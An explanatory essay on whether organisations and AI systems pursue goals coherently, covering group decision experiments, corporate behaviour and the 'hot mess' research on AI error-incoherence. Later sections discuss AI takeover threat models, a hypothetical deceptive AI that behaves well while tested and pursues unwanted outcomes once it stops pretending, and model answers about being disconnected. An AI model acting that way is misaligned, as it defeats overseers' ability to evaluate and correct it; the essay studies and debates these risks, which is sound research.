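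Wildschut and colleagues attribute the effect to greater fear and greed. Group members expect other groups to exploit them, and they encourage each other to put their own group first. Garza, Becker and Kugler tested these motives separately in two other games, one in which only fear gives players a reason to compete and one in which only greed does. Groups were more competitive than individuals in both games, and the difference was largest in the prisoner's dilemma, which involves both motives.

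Anonymity may also play a part, because nobody outside the group can tell who wanted to compete. But Wildschut, Van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual—Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, found that groups became less cooperative when their members had to answer for their choices. They argue that group members feel pressure to favour their own side, and that accountability adds to it. A union negotiator who has to justify a deal to the members may feel less free to compromise than one who can negotiate in private.

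A few determined people can also make a group competitive. In one experiment, a single member who wanted to refuse cooperation caused the whole group to refuse more than half the time.

But in games where both sides gain by making matching choices, teams coordinated better than individuals and earned more. Kugler and colleagues conclude from two auction experiments that groups are more likely than individuals to bid too much. Charness and Sutter describe largely the same research but report that most of the differences were not statistically significant.

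### From students to organisations

Nearly all of these experiments used groups of two to five people, usually students who decided within minutes. Small size isn't necessarily a problem, because small groups make many of the decisions in large organisations. The committee that sets American interest rates, for example, has twelve members. Alan Blinder and John Morgan had students manage a simulated economy by setting interest rates, and groups made better decisions than individuals without taking longer.

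A more serious problem is that the experimenters gave the groups their goals. Members usually shared the winnings equally, so they all wanted the same thing and disagreed only about how to get it. The councillors' cycle arises because they want different things, which is also common in organisations. A sales department may want more products while the factory wants fewer, and discussion will not show that either is mistaken. Experiments on groups with a common payoff therefore provide little evidence about whether an organisation can form consistent goals.

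The evidence on competitiveness is more likely to apply to real organisations. It comes from many more comparisons, and employees have strong reasons to favour their own organisation. But students in an experiment often meet the other side only once and needn't worry about their reputation. Two companies that have traded for twenty years have much more to lose by cheating each other, and can sign enforceable contracts. Their negotiators may also come to like each other. Organisations could therefore be less competitive than groups of students, even if they are more competitive than individuals would be in the same position.

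In 2002, Prather and Middleton found no significant difference in returns between mutual funds run by teams and funds run by one person. If groups were generally more rational, the team-run funds should have earned more. This is only a partial check, but it uses real decisions that professionals make repeatedly with large sums at stake.

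## Do companies and states pursue goals of their own?

Outside the laboratory, a company's goals have to come from its owners, its managers, the law or the pressure of competition. Social scientists describe the result in two very different ways.

On one view, a firm is a single agent that maximises its profit. Economists defend this view mainly with an argument that Milton Friedman and others made in the 1950s. On this argument, a firm that passes up profits will lose business to more efficient rivals, or someone will buy it and run it better. The firms that survive should therefore behave like profit maximisers, whether or not anyone in them is trying to. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, points out that this case rests much more on logic than on evidence.

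In the other view, a firm's behaviour is the balance that people who want different things reach through their agreements. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes a corporation as a legal fiction that connects contracts among individuals, such as shareholders, managers and lenders. The price of wheat also results from bargains between people with conflicting aims, but we don't usually say that the wheat market has a goal.

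Their theory also explains why a firm might fall short of maximum profit. A manager who owns the whole firm pays the full price of a needless $1,000 carpet for his office. If he sells 90% of the shares, the carpet costs him only $100. Jensen and Meckling use the term "agency costs" for the losses from such conflicts between managers and shareholders and the cost of preventing them.

Richard Cyert and James March wrote in 1963 that individuals have goals and "collectivities of people do not". They saw a firm as a political coalition whose members never fully resolve their conflicts. A firm might give its union a pay rise in spring, then postpone repairs in autumn to satisfy its lenders, without anyone deciding whether the union or the lenders matter more.

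The two pictures conflict less than they seem to, because bargaining can produce steady behaviour. A firm with rival departments may still respond to every change in its market in whatever way earns the most money. It would then count as seeking profit, however its members reached their decisions, because that goal would predict what it does.

### Three explanations of one decision

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. The political scientist Graham Allison explained this decision with three different models in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968).

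The rational policy model treats the government as one person choosing between options. In the Cuban missile crisis, doing nothing would have left the Soviet missiles in place, and bombing them would have killed Soviet soldiers and risked a nuclear war. A blockade showed that the United States was serious while leaving the Soviet leader a chance to back down.

The organisational process model treats the government as a set of large organisations whose routines limit what its leaders can do. Kennedy considered an air strike, but the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. The Navy already had the ships and procedures for a blockade.

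In the bureaucratic politics model, decisions come from bargaining among officials. Allison says they result from "compromise, coalition, competition, and confusion", as quoted by Wikisum, a collection of book summaries. During the Cuban missile crisis, the military chiefs wanted to attack. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, favoured a blockade, and the president's brother Robert compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. On this account, Kennedy chose the blockade because enough of the people he trusted would support it.

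All three models fit the blockade, so the blockade alone can't show which is right. They differ on what would have happened in other circumstances. If Kennedy had had more aggressive advisers, for example, the bureaucratic model suggests he might have bombed Cuba, while the rational model suggests he would have made the same choice. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein complains that even the revised 1999 version of Allison's book doesn't explain the crisis or resolve all the conceptual problems of the original.

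Nearly all of Kennedy's advisers wanted the missiles removed, however, and they argued mainly about how to do it. A government can therefore have a fairly definite goal, while how it pursues that goal depends on who takes part in the decision and what the armed forces have practised.

### Do power companies maximise profit?

Profit is easier to measure than national security, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is maximising it. A high price might be a mistake, or it might reflect high costs that only the company knows about.

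*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by studying an electricity market in Texas. Power companies planned their output a day ahead, and an auction then corrected any difference between the plans and the demand. Each company stated how much more or less it would generate at each price, and all of them received the price at which supply met demand. The researchers knew how efficiently each plant burned fuel and what the fuel cost, so they could calculate which bids would have earned each company the most, given what its rivals actually bid.

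The study covered 99 electricity auctions between August 2002 and January 2003, by which time the companies had been bidding every hour for a year. Only one company, Reliant, earned more than half of the extra profit available from bidding well. The others typically asked too much. If a company can generate a unit of power for $25 and the market price is $30, it misses a $5 profit by asking for $45, and a rival with higher costs generates the power instead.

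These mistakes were expensive. Each company could have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more by bidding optimally than by using the auction only to meet its existing contracts. The companies could have done better without any secret information, because the grid operator published their combined bids two days after each auction. All but one would have earned significantly more by calculating the best reply to the bids from three days earlier and submitting that.

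Hortaçsu and colleagues considered whether the companies had good reasons for their bids. Collusion is an unlikely explanation, because many small companies earned nothing from the auctions and would have needed secret payments from the large ones. Difficulty changing output is also an unlikely explanation, because the plants could do so quickly and cheaply. Competition was slow to correct the mistakes, since only one of the companies had changed hands by 2005.

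The researchers explained the differences using a model in which players reason to different depths, as they do in the beauty contest. The simplest companies ignore the chance to profit from the auction. Companies at the next level assume that all their rivals are that simple and choose the best reply, and so on. Larger companies reasoned more deeply, and size had a larger effect than anything else the researchers measured, including managers' education. When a nuclear plant's two-month shutdown made the market less competitive, only the companies classed as sophisticated under the model adjusted their bids.

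This is some of the best evidence that larger organisations behave more like the economist's maximiser. They probably do so because a given improvement in bidding earns more for a company with more power stations, which gives it more reason to hire experts. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier study of the same market, also concluded that the amount at stake affects whether firms are willing and able to bid strategically. It found that smaller firms improved over time, whereas Hortaçsu and colleagues found no substantial learning.

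The results also bear on whether companies act unprofitably because they lack ability or because profit isn't their goal. Leaving a cheap power station idle doesn't obviously benefit a company's managers, workers or customers, so a conflict between their goals would not explain it well. The smaller companies probably wanted the money but didn't know how to get it, or didn't think the auction deserved much attention because it handled only 2% to 5% of the power traded.

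### Why do shops charge the same price everywhere?

Large companies also forgo profit. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) found that most American grocery, drugstore and general merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in every store, although their customers differ greatly in how they respond to prices.

Charging the same price at every branch can reduce a chain's profit. Suppose a jar of coffee costs the chain $1. At its branch in a rich suburb, the most profitable price is $3, at which it sells 200 jars and makes a profit of $400. At its branch in a poorer district, the most profitable price is $2, at which it sells 100 jars and makes a profit of $100. If the chain charges $2.50 at both, it sells 250 jars in the suburb and 50 in the poorer district, and its total profit is $450 instead of $500.

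DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain gives up $16 million a year in profit by not adjusting its prices to what each branch's customers will pay. But the differences in average prices between chains are roughly what a profit-maximising company would choose, so chains do seem to respond to what their customers as a whole will pay.

People in the industry often told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that chains charge everyone the same because of managers' inertia and concern for the brand's image. Inertia is a failure to maximise profit, but a chain that keeps its customers' goodwill through uniform prices may earn more in the long run.

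Uniform prices may also soften competition. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of 11 million observations of digital camera sales. The study found that national pricing can be more profitable for large chains that face competitors. If the same is true of groceries, the chains could never have earned some of the missing $16 million. They may also be less rigid than they seemed, since *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?* (Kim and Navarrete, 2026) shows that uniform pricing varies between products within food categories.

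### Do football teams maximise their chances of winning?

Romer looked for a business decision with a clearer right answer and found one in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and if it fails, the other team takes over where the ball lies. On the fourth down, most teams kick, either to send the ball far from their own end or, if they are close enough, to try for a field goal worth three points. They could instead "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards. The coach's choice probably affects profits only through whether the team wins or loses, so a team that wants profit should maximise its chance of winning.

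Romer used over 700 professional games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many more points than its opponent a team could expect to score from each position on the field. He concentrated on the first quarter, when teams don't yet need to adjust their tactics to the score.

Suppose a team is two yards from a touchdown, which is worth about seven points. A field goal is almost certain to succeed, but the other team then receives the ball from a kickoff, which is worth 0.6 points to it. The kick is therefore worth 2.4 points overall and a touchdown about 6.4. If the team goes for a touchdown and fails, its opponent has to start right in front of its own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the attacking team. Teams succeed about 45% of the time, so going for it is worth

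0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points.

That is 1.3 points more than kicking. Each point adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, so going for it adds about three. Romer gives figures for two similar decisions as well:

| Position on fourth down | Chance of success needed | Actual chance | Gain in chance of winning | How often teams kicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yards from a touchdown | 18% | 45% | 3 points | 9 times out of 9 |
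| 1 yard from a touchdown | 16% | 62% | 5 points | about half the time |
| 1 yard to gain, 35 to 40 yards from the goal line | 39% | 64% | 2.5 points | about half the time |

In the first quarter, football teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs when they should have gone for it, but went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 when they should have kicked. Bad arithmetic alone would have produced errors in both directions.

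Romer had to estimate the chance of success mostly from third downs, because teams rarely went for it on fourth down. But when he checked 1,338 actual attempts, they turned out almost exactly as he predicted. He also found no sign that a failed play demoralised a team and made it play worse afterwards.

Romer suggests that coaches may have been trying to maximise something else. They may, for instance, dislike seeing their chance of winning fall when a gamble fails, even if it was worth taking. They might also expect more blame for a failed gamble than for losing in the usual way, in which case their caution is an agency cost. Or they may simply not have known better. *What was lost?*, a later study, reported no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions in response to Romer's work, even after the New York Times began publishing recommendations during games. Teams have become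 bolder since the late 2010s, which suggests that at least part of their caution was a mistake.

Football is a hard case for the argument from competition. Coaches earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year, and they could easily copy any team that did better. Yet each team lost only about one win every three seasons through caution, which is probably too little for competition to correct quickly. The same may be true of a retailer that loses a small part of its revenue through poor pricing. Competition can make organisations pursue a goal fairly well, but still leave them well short of the best they could do.

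### A campaign that outlived its founders

The American tobacco companies' campaign on smoking and health is one of the best-documented examples of organisations pursuing a goal for decades. In December 1953, after researchers had produced cancers in mice with cigarette tar, the heads of the leading companies met in New York and agreed to respond together. The next month, in a statement published in newspapers across the country, they questioned the evidence and promised to fund research into smoking and health. They set up a joint research committee and later a lobbying organisation, the Tobacco Institute.

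Forty years later, the heads of seven tobacco companies, none of whom had been in charge in 1953, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The government sued the companies in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. The companies argued that their promises of 1954 were sincere and that they had kept them. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006, in *Final Opinion*, that the companies had coordinated their research, public relations and marketing to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. An appeals court upheld the relevant parts of her ruling in 2009, according to later cases listed by the legal database vLex.

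The law required the government to prove that the companies formed an "enterprise", roughly an association with a common purpose that continues over time. Kessler found that they did, but a legal enterprise need not be an agent. The campaign could have continued because it was a goal of the group, or because each generation of managers had the same reasons to continue it.

The managers had such reasons. Admitting that cigarettes caused cancer would have reduced sales and helped sick smokers to sue. One company changed its conduct when its interests changed. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, had much less to lose, and in 1997 it broke with the others by admitting, as part of a legal settlement, that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. If the campaign had become a goal of the whole group, independent of its members' interests, Liggett would have found it harder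 to leave.

But the managers had those interests mainly because of their jobs. A cancer researcher who became head of a tobacco company would have gained a strong reason to deny what he had previously taught, and lost it when he retired. The companies chose the managers, paid them according to results, and kept the lawyers and research programmes that made it easy to continue the denial. Each company's behaviour served its profits through several complete changes of management, so the company itself was seeking a goal.

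The joint campaign looks more like an alliance of such companies than a further agent above them. The Tobacco Institute spoke for it, so it was more organised than Pettit's spontaneous strikers. But it lasted only as long as it suited the members, who competed and advertised against each other throughout.

The court case also shows how long a large organisation can sustain a legal fight. Kessler ordered the companies to publish statements correcting what they had told the public. After years of appeals, the statements ran as advertisements in 2017 and 2018. Another order, in December 2022, required the companies to display them in shops.

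### Are organisations immortal?

Most companies die young, although people sometimes call them immortal because the law sets no limit on how long they can exist. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 North American companies that were publicly traded between 1950 and 2009. Fortune's *This is how long your business will last according to science* (2015) gives their typical lifespan as about ten years.

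Daepp and colleagues found that a company's risk of dying stayed roughly constant over long periods. If half of all companies disappear within ten years, the share left after t years is

0.5^(t/10).

A quarter of companies would survive for 20 years and about 0.8% for 70 years. A company would have a 6.7% chance of disappearing in any one year, about the same as the yearly chance of death for an American in their early eighties.

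British data are similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 companies (1.26%) survived for 70 years after 1948. If the risk of disappearing had been constant, half of the remaining companies would have disappeared about every 11 years.

The constant risk also raises a problem for Friedman's argument. If competition steadily removed the least profitable companies, the survivors should be better than average, and their risk of dying should fall with age. A constant risk suggests that this selection is weak, or that the survivors lose their advantage as markets change. However, Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, used American and British data that included start-ups and found a mortality curve shaped broadly like the human one rather than a constant risk.

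A company can disappear from such data without failing, because a rival may buy it. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson, for example, merged with R.J. Reynolds in 2004, while the government's case against both was still going on. The new company kept selling their cigarettes, so the goal outlasted Brown & Williamson. These figures therefore understate how long corporate goals last, though a buyer can also close a company's factories and drop its plans. The figures also leave out states, churches and universities, some of which have lasted for centuries. People remember the long-lived ones partly because they survived, so they are a poor guide to how long such organisations usually last.

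### Strength, persistence and resources

None of this shows that organisations pursue their goals more strongly than people do. The Texas companies, the retailers and the football teams all missed opportunities worth millions of dollars or several games. A fair comparison would need a single person making the same decisions with the same money at stake, and none of these studies included one. There is some reason to expect organisations to be more single-minded, because a company can employ people to work only on electricity bids, whereas a person also has to sleep and look after children. But those employees have goals of their own, and the football coaches may have been protecting their reputations at their teams' expense.

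Organisations can pursue a goal for longer than a person can. A person's plans usually end at death or retirement, but a company can replace all its staff and keep the same goal. Few companies last long enough for this to matter much, though. A typical listed company disappears after a quarter of the length of a working life, so most employees will probably outlast their company's goals.

The difference in resources is much larger and more certain. If one cigarette seller had denied the evidence on cancer from 1953 until he died, hardly anyone would have noticed. The tobacco companies had a far greater effect, even if they wanted profit no more than he did, because they could pay for laboratories, national advertising and half a century of lawyers.

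## Are more intelligent entities more coherent?

People who fear a misaligned superintelligence have in mind a machine that is extremely capable and steadily pursues one goal, like the strawberry-picking AI in Chiang's essay. If these properties normally go together, anyone who builds a very intelligent machine should expect it to be single-minded. Large organisations look like a test of whether the two go together, because organisations can do far more than one person can and people have watched them for centuries.

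In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, proposed the hot mess hypothesis, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He noted that humans, apparently the most intelligent animals, have conflicting and changing goals and often sabotage themselves. If AI follows the same pattern, a superintelligent system could still do damage, but through erratic mistakes rather than a long campaign against people.

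### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying fourteen scientists he knew. Four of them together listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and organisations such as companies, governments and charities. Five of the scientists, one of whom had also helped list the entities, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

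*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) restates the study's design. Different people ranked intelligence and coherence, none of them knew the hypothesis, and each received the list in a random order. Those ranking intelligence had to judge an entity's abilities, regardless of how well it used them. Those ranking coherence got one question in three wordings, which asked how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as maximising a single fixed utility function (a formula that scores every outcome), how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

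Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and compared them separately for living creatures, organisations and AI models. In all three classes, the entities that one set of raters thought more intelligent were the ones that the other set thought less coherent.

The classes did not follow a single trend, though. AI models were rated far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent. Organisations also did not fit the pattern for individuals, and Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether companies are more intelligent or more coherent than people, perhaps because their internal rules direct many people towards one goal. If so, he suggested, AI developers might do better to get many models working together than to make each model more powerful. He later studied this question with Shen and colleagues.

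This part of the result only weakly supports DeWitt, because at least one rater made the same inference from size that DeWitt does. That rater placed every organisation above every person in intelligence because organisations are built out of people, and did not know how else to compare them. With only five raters, one person's ranking also shifts the average. If four raters put a charity 30th out of 60 and the fifth puts it 5th, its average rank rises to 25th.

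### What the raters may have been measuring

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment. Its few raters all had or were working towards a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. The trend was still larger than the statistical uncertainty in the averages, but the disagreement suggests that the raters understood the question in different ways.

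The three wordings differ in meaning. On LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, a commenter on the post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* points out that the first two wordings suggest an entity that wants one well-defined thing, whereas the third is about parts that work against each other. A university that teaches, does research and runs a hospital has many goals, and no simple formula describes what it does. But it is incoherent in the third sense only if its parts conflict, for example if the hospital keeps hiring away staff needed for teaching. Another commenter thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is much more capable. That is plausible, but the difference may largely be that Google now does more things.

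Raters may also confuse coherence with being easy to understand. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the possibility that crows are as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of a crow's reasons for acting.

The choice of organisations could also have produced a trend. Suppose that half of all organisations are clever and, independently, half are single-minded, and that an organisation becomes well known only if it is at least one of these. Then all the well-known organisations that aren't clever will be single-minded, but only half of the clever ones will be. Anyone who lists organisations from memory would find that the clever ones are less coherent, even though the two properties are unrelated among organisations in general.

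An objective measure would avoid some of these problems. Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring how much of an organisation's scarcest resource, such as money or staff time, goes on activities not directly linked to its mission. This would require awkward decisions, such as whether a charity's fundraising counts as part of its mission. In the nearest thing to such a measure so far, larger power companies in Texas came closer to maximising profit than smaller ones, which suggests that larger organisations are more coherent, not less.

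### Does a hot mess do less harm?

Suppose the hypothesis is true. It still wouldn't follow that more intelligent entities are less dangerous, because they may have so much more ability that they can afford to waste a lot of it. Sohl-Dickstein proposed a rough formula:

effective capability = total capability × the fraction applied coherently.

A more capable entity can be less coherent and still be a more formidable opponent. Suppose one entity has 100 units of capability and applies 80% of them coherently, while another has 1,000 units and applies only 20% coherently. The first has an effective capability of 80, and the second has 200.

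Critics on LessWrong made the same point with examples. An amoeba's behaviour fits a simple goal better than a person's does, but people kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink. The raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet Congress passes laws that bind everyone in the country. A machine could overpower people without being more coherent than a human institution if it had enough ability and enough coherence to use it.

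I think this objection refutes the strongest reading of the survey, that incoherence would make a superintelligence safe. But the way AI fails still matters for how people should prepare, even if incoherence and coherent pursuit of the wrong goal are both dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein expects incoherent AI to cause harms like those from industrial accidents and misinformation, and he argues that people would notice the incoherence at every stage of development. A coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with people's interests.

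### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In their 2026 study, Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced opinions about coherence with measurements of AI models' errors. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, and one that failed in a different way each time would have high variance. Hägele and colleagues defined error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

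error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

where both totals cover all the questions in a set. It runs from 0, when every error is the same each time, to 1, when the errors cancel out on average.

A simple case shows how the measure behaves. On a question with two options, suppose a model picks the wrong one at random a fraction q of the time. If error is the squared distance from the right answer, bias² is 2q² and variance is 2q(1 − q). The total is 2q, so the error-incoherence is 1 − q. Four imaginary models taking a test of 100 such questions would score as follows:

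| Pattern of errors | Share of answers wrong | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten questions wrong every time | 10% | 0% |
| Each question wrong one time in ten | 10% | 90% |
| Each question wrong one time in a thousand | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Pure guessing | 50% | 50% |

The first two models are equally accurate, but the first makes mistakes like a student who has misunderstood one topic, and the second like a careless student. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related measure based on the probabilities models assign to each option, and they report that squared errors gave similar results.

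They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes. These were among the leading reasoning models in summer 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

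### Longer reasoning, larger models and combined answers

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of this reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length on every task and in every model. In software repair, it rose with the number of actions the model took. In one extreme case, which the researchers chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

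Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the MMLU questions, and on easy questions a larger share of their remaining errors was systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama3 was an exception on the hardest questions. On both tests, the length of a model's reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

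The researchers also trained small models to pursue a goal step by step. They wrote a program that moves downhill to the lowest point of a mathematical surface, recorded 20,000 of its runs, and trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to predict each next step. The models then made complete runs on their own. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. This suggests that greater size did more to help the models learn where to go than to make them reliable at getting there.

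Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but much less than it varied between the naturally long and short answers. Combining answers worked better. Using 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, the researchers averaged them in batches of up to 32. As theory predicts, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias alone, so that

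error-incoherence = (variance / E) / (bias² + variance / E).

If a single answer has equal bias² and variance, its error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging four answers lowers this to 20%, and averaging 32 lowers it to 3%.

The same arithmetic applies when someone averages a crowd's separate guesses. The crowd's errors will be more consistent than its members' errors, so groups can be more coherent than individuals in this narrow sense, even if the crowd has no goal. Hägele and colleagues note that this method has a practical limit, because an AI system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. A company has the same problem with a merger, because it can't make 32 attempts and average the results.

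Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In their blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They think researchers should worry relatively more about training a system towards a badly chosen goal, which remains dangerous no matter how consistent the system's errors are.

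### Objections to the measure

RobertM argues in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that the share of a model's error that comes from variance is weak evidence about whether it has dangerous goals. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It counts as incoherent because nearly all its error comes from variance, but both numbers are tiny, and he sees no reason to find this reassuring. A broken program that always gives the same answer counts as highly coherent, because none of its error comes from variance.

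The table above supports him. The model that is wrong one time in a thousand gets the highest incoherence score, and pure guessing gets a much lower score, even though in ordinary language the guesser is the incoherent one. The measure describes what a model's failures look like, but not how rare they are or how steadily the model pursues its target the rest of the time.

One co-author replied under the post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Another co-author apologised for overstatements in the blog post but defended the research, arguing that RobertM's imaginary model really would be safer than one with the opposite mixture, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from one attempt to the next. That is a fair answer for models with the same total error, but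 it doesn't help compare a weak model with a very powerful one.

RobertM also objects that the study assumes that AI systems don't hide their aims. The second author answers that a deceptive system would consistently reach an outcome people don't want, so its failures would show up as bias. Those failures would count as bias by definition, but the system would behave well while researchers were testing it. Its bias would appear only once it stopped pretending, which these experiments could not detect.

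RobertM accepts that the study found more incoherence in longer tasks, but thinks its summary misrepresents the effect of model size. He reads most of the experiments as showing that coherence stayed the same or improved with size. In Gemma3, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The second author replied that two of three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two are the 2023 survey and the valley experiment, whose largest model was thousands of times smaller than the largest Qwen3 model. The evidence supports the revised blog post's more cautious statement that making models larger doesn't reliably make their errors more coherent.

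Even the finding about length has more than one explanation. A commenter called it trivial, since models make more random mistakes on harder tasks. That alone would not explain it, because the guesser in the table makes five times as many mistakes as the careless student but has a lower error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a better explanation, which is that for many questions a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can do so for several. Longer reasoning would then come with more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out.

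*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure also combines failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up something it needed to know, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post proposes testing for the first cause by repeating the crucial instruction just before the model acts. If the model then behaves properly, its goals were fine and it had only lost track of them. The author expects losing track to explain most failures in long tasks, but hasn't run the test.

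### Will training make AI more coherent?

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves from one state to the next as it produces text, and almost no possible systems of this kind steadily pursue a fixed goal. RobertM replies, quoting an answer from an AI model, that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. Developers do not pick systems at random, and they work hard to train models to be useful. The paper's second author agrees, and says the point is that developers have to work to produce any such property, whether it is grammatical English or the pursuit of a fixed goal. This author argues that developers work to reduce a model's total error without trying to change how much of it is bias and how much is variance.

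That leaves open how much work developers will put into coherence. They have a strong commercial reason to try, since a customer who wants a program written over several days has little use for a system that drifts from the task after an hour. If they succeed, the system's successful behaviour will become more coherent, whatever happens to the mix of its remaining errors.

Sohl-Dickstein wrote in 2023 that people should worry more if intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, and on one measure they already do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The chance of a cycle fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest.

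*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a similar trend with questions from the website Quora, where more capable models were less likely to have cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some weaker models tend to choose an option by its position, first or second, which can itself create cycles. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. In a second test, on work tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

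Avoiding cycles is also a fairly easy test. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) checked whether models' preferences carried over to altered versions of the same statements, and found the models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Reasoning before choosing seemed to affect coherence more than model size did. This is compatible with the finding that long reasoning goes with inconsistent errors, because that study measured whether a model's mistakes repeat, not whether its choices fit together.

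A model can also rank outcomes consistently but fail to act on that ranking for long, as a person can want to write a novel for years without finishing one. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models are more coherent, but adds that the character a model presents still drifts over long conversations and tasks. It also describes methods for training models directly to give the same answer when only an irrelevant detail of the question changes. Organisations have no close equivalent, because a company can write rules for its sales staff and factory managers but can't adjust those people thousands of times until their promises agree.

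## Does human power come from individual minds or from groups?

Introductions to AI risk often begin by arguing that humans came to dominate other animals because they were more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than a person would come to dominate humans. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Grace (2022) rejects the first step, as she thinks humans are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations. If she is right, an AI system somewhat cleverer than any person could still be far weaker than a society.

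### From the Stone Age to the Manhattan Project

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. The intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them produced most of what Bob enjoys. Bob also lives among people who coordinate much better. Alice might occasionally trade at a meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and instant messaging.

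Cleverness doesn't seem to make a big difference within one society either. Geniuses today live much as other people do, and Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. A person twice as clever as anybody else would get a larger share of the technology that everybody can buy, rather than technology twice as good.

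Grace then considers what one clever newcomer could add. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his extraordinary mind. She concludes that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to produce better weapons than a society can is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. If the project took three years, for example, it used 300,000 person-years, and an AI that did the work of ten people would need 30,000 years to do it alone.

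That figure exaggerates how much thinking the project needed, because most of the workers built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium. A far cleverer physicist might have saved years of design work, but workers would still have had to build the plants. The example is therefore better evidence that minds need labour and materials than that one mind can't matter much. Grace thinks a few people may have halved the work the project needed, though she suspects they were mostly the ones running it.

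She also makes an exception for problems that extra people don't help to solve. If the best mathematicians all fail at a problem, humanity as a whole fails too. An AI needs to be only slightly better than the best mathematician to surpass all of society at that task.

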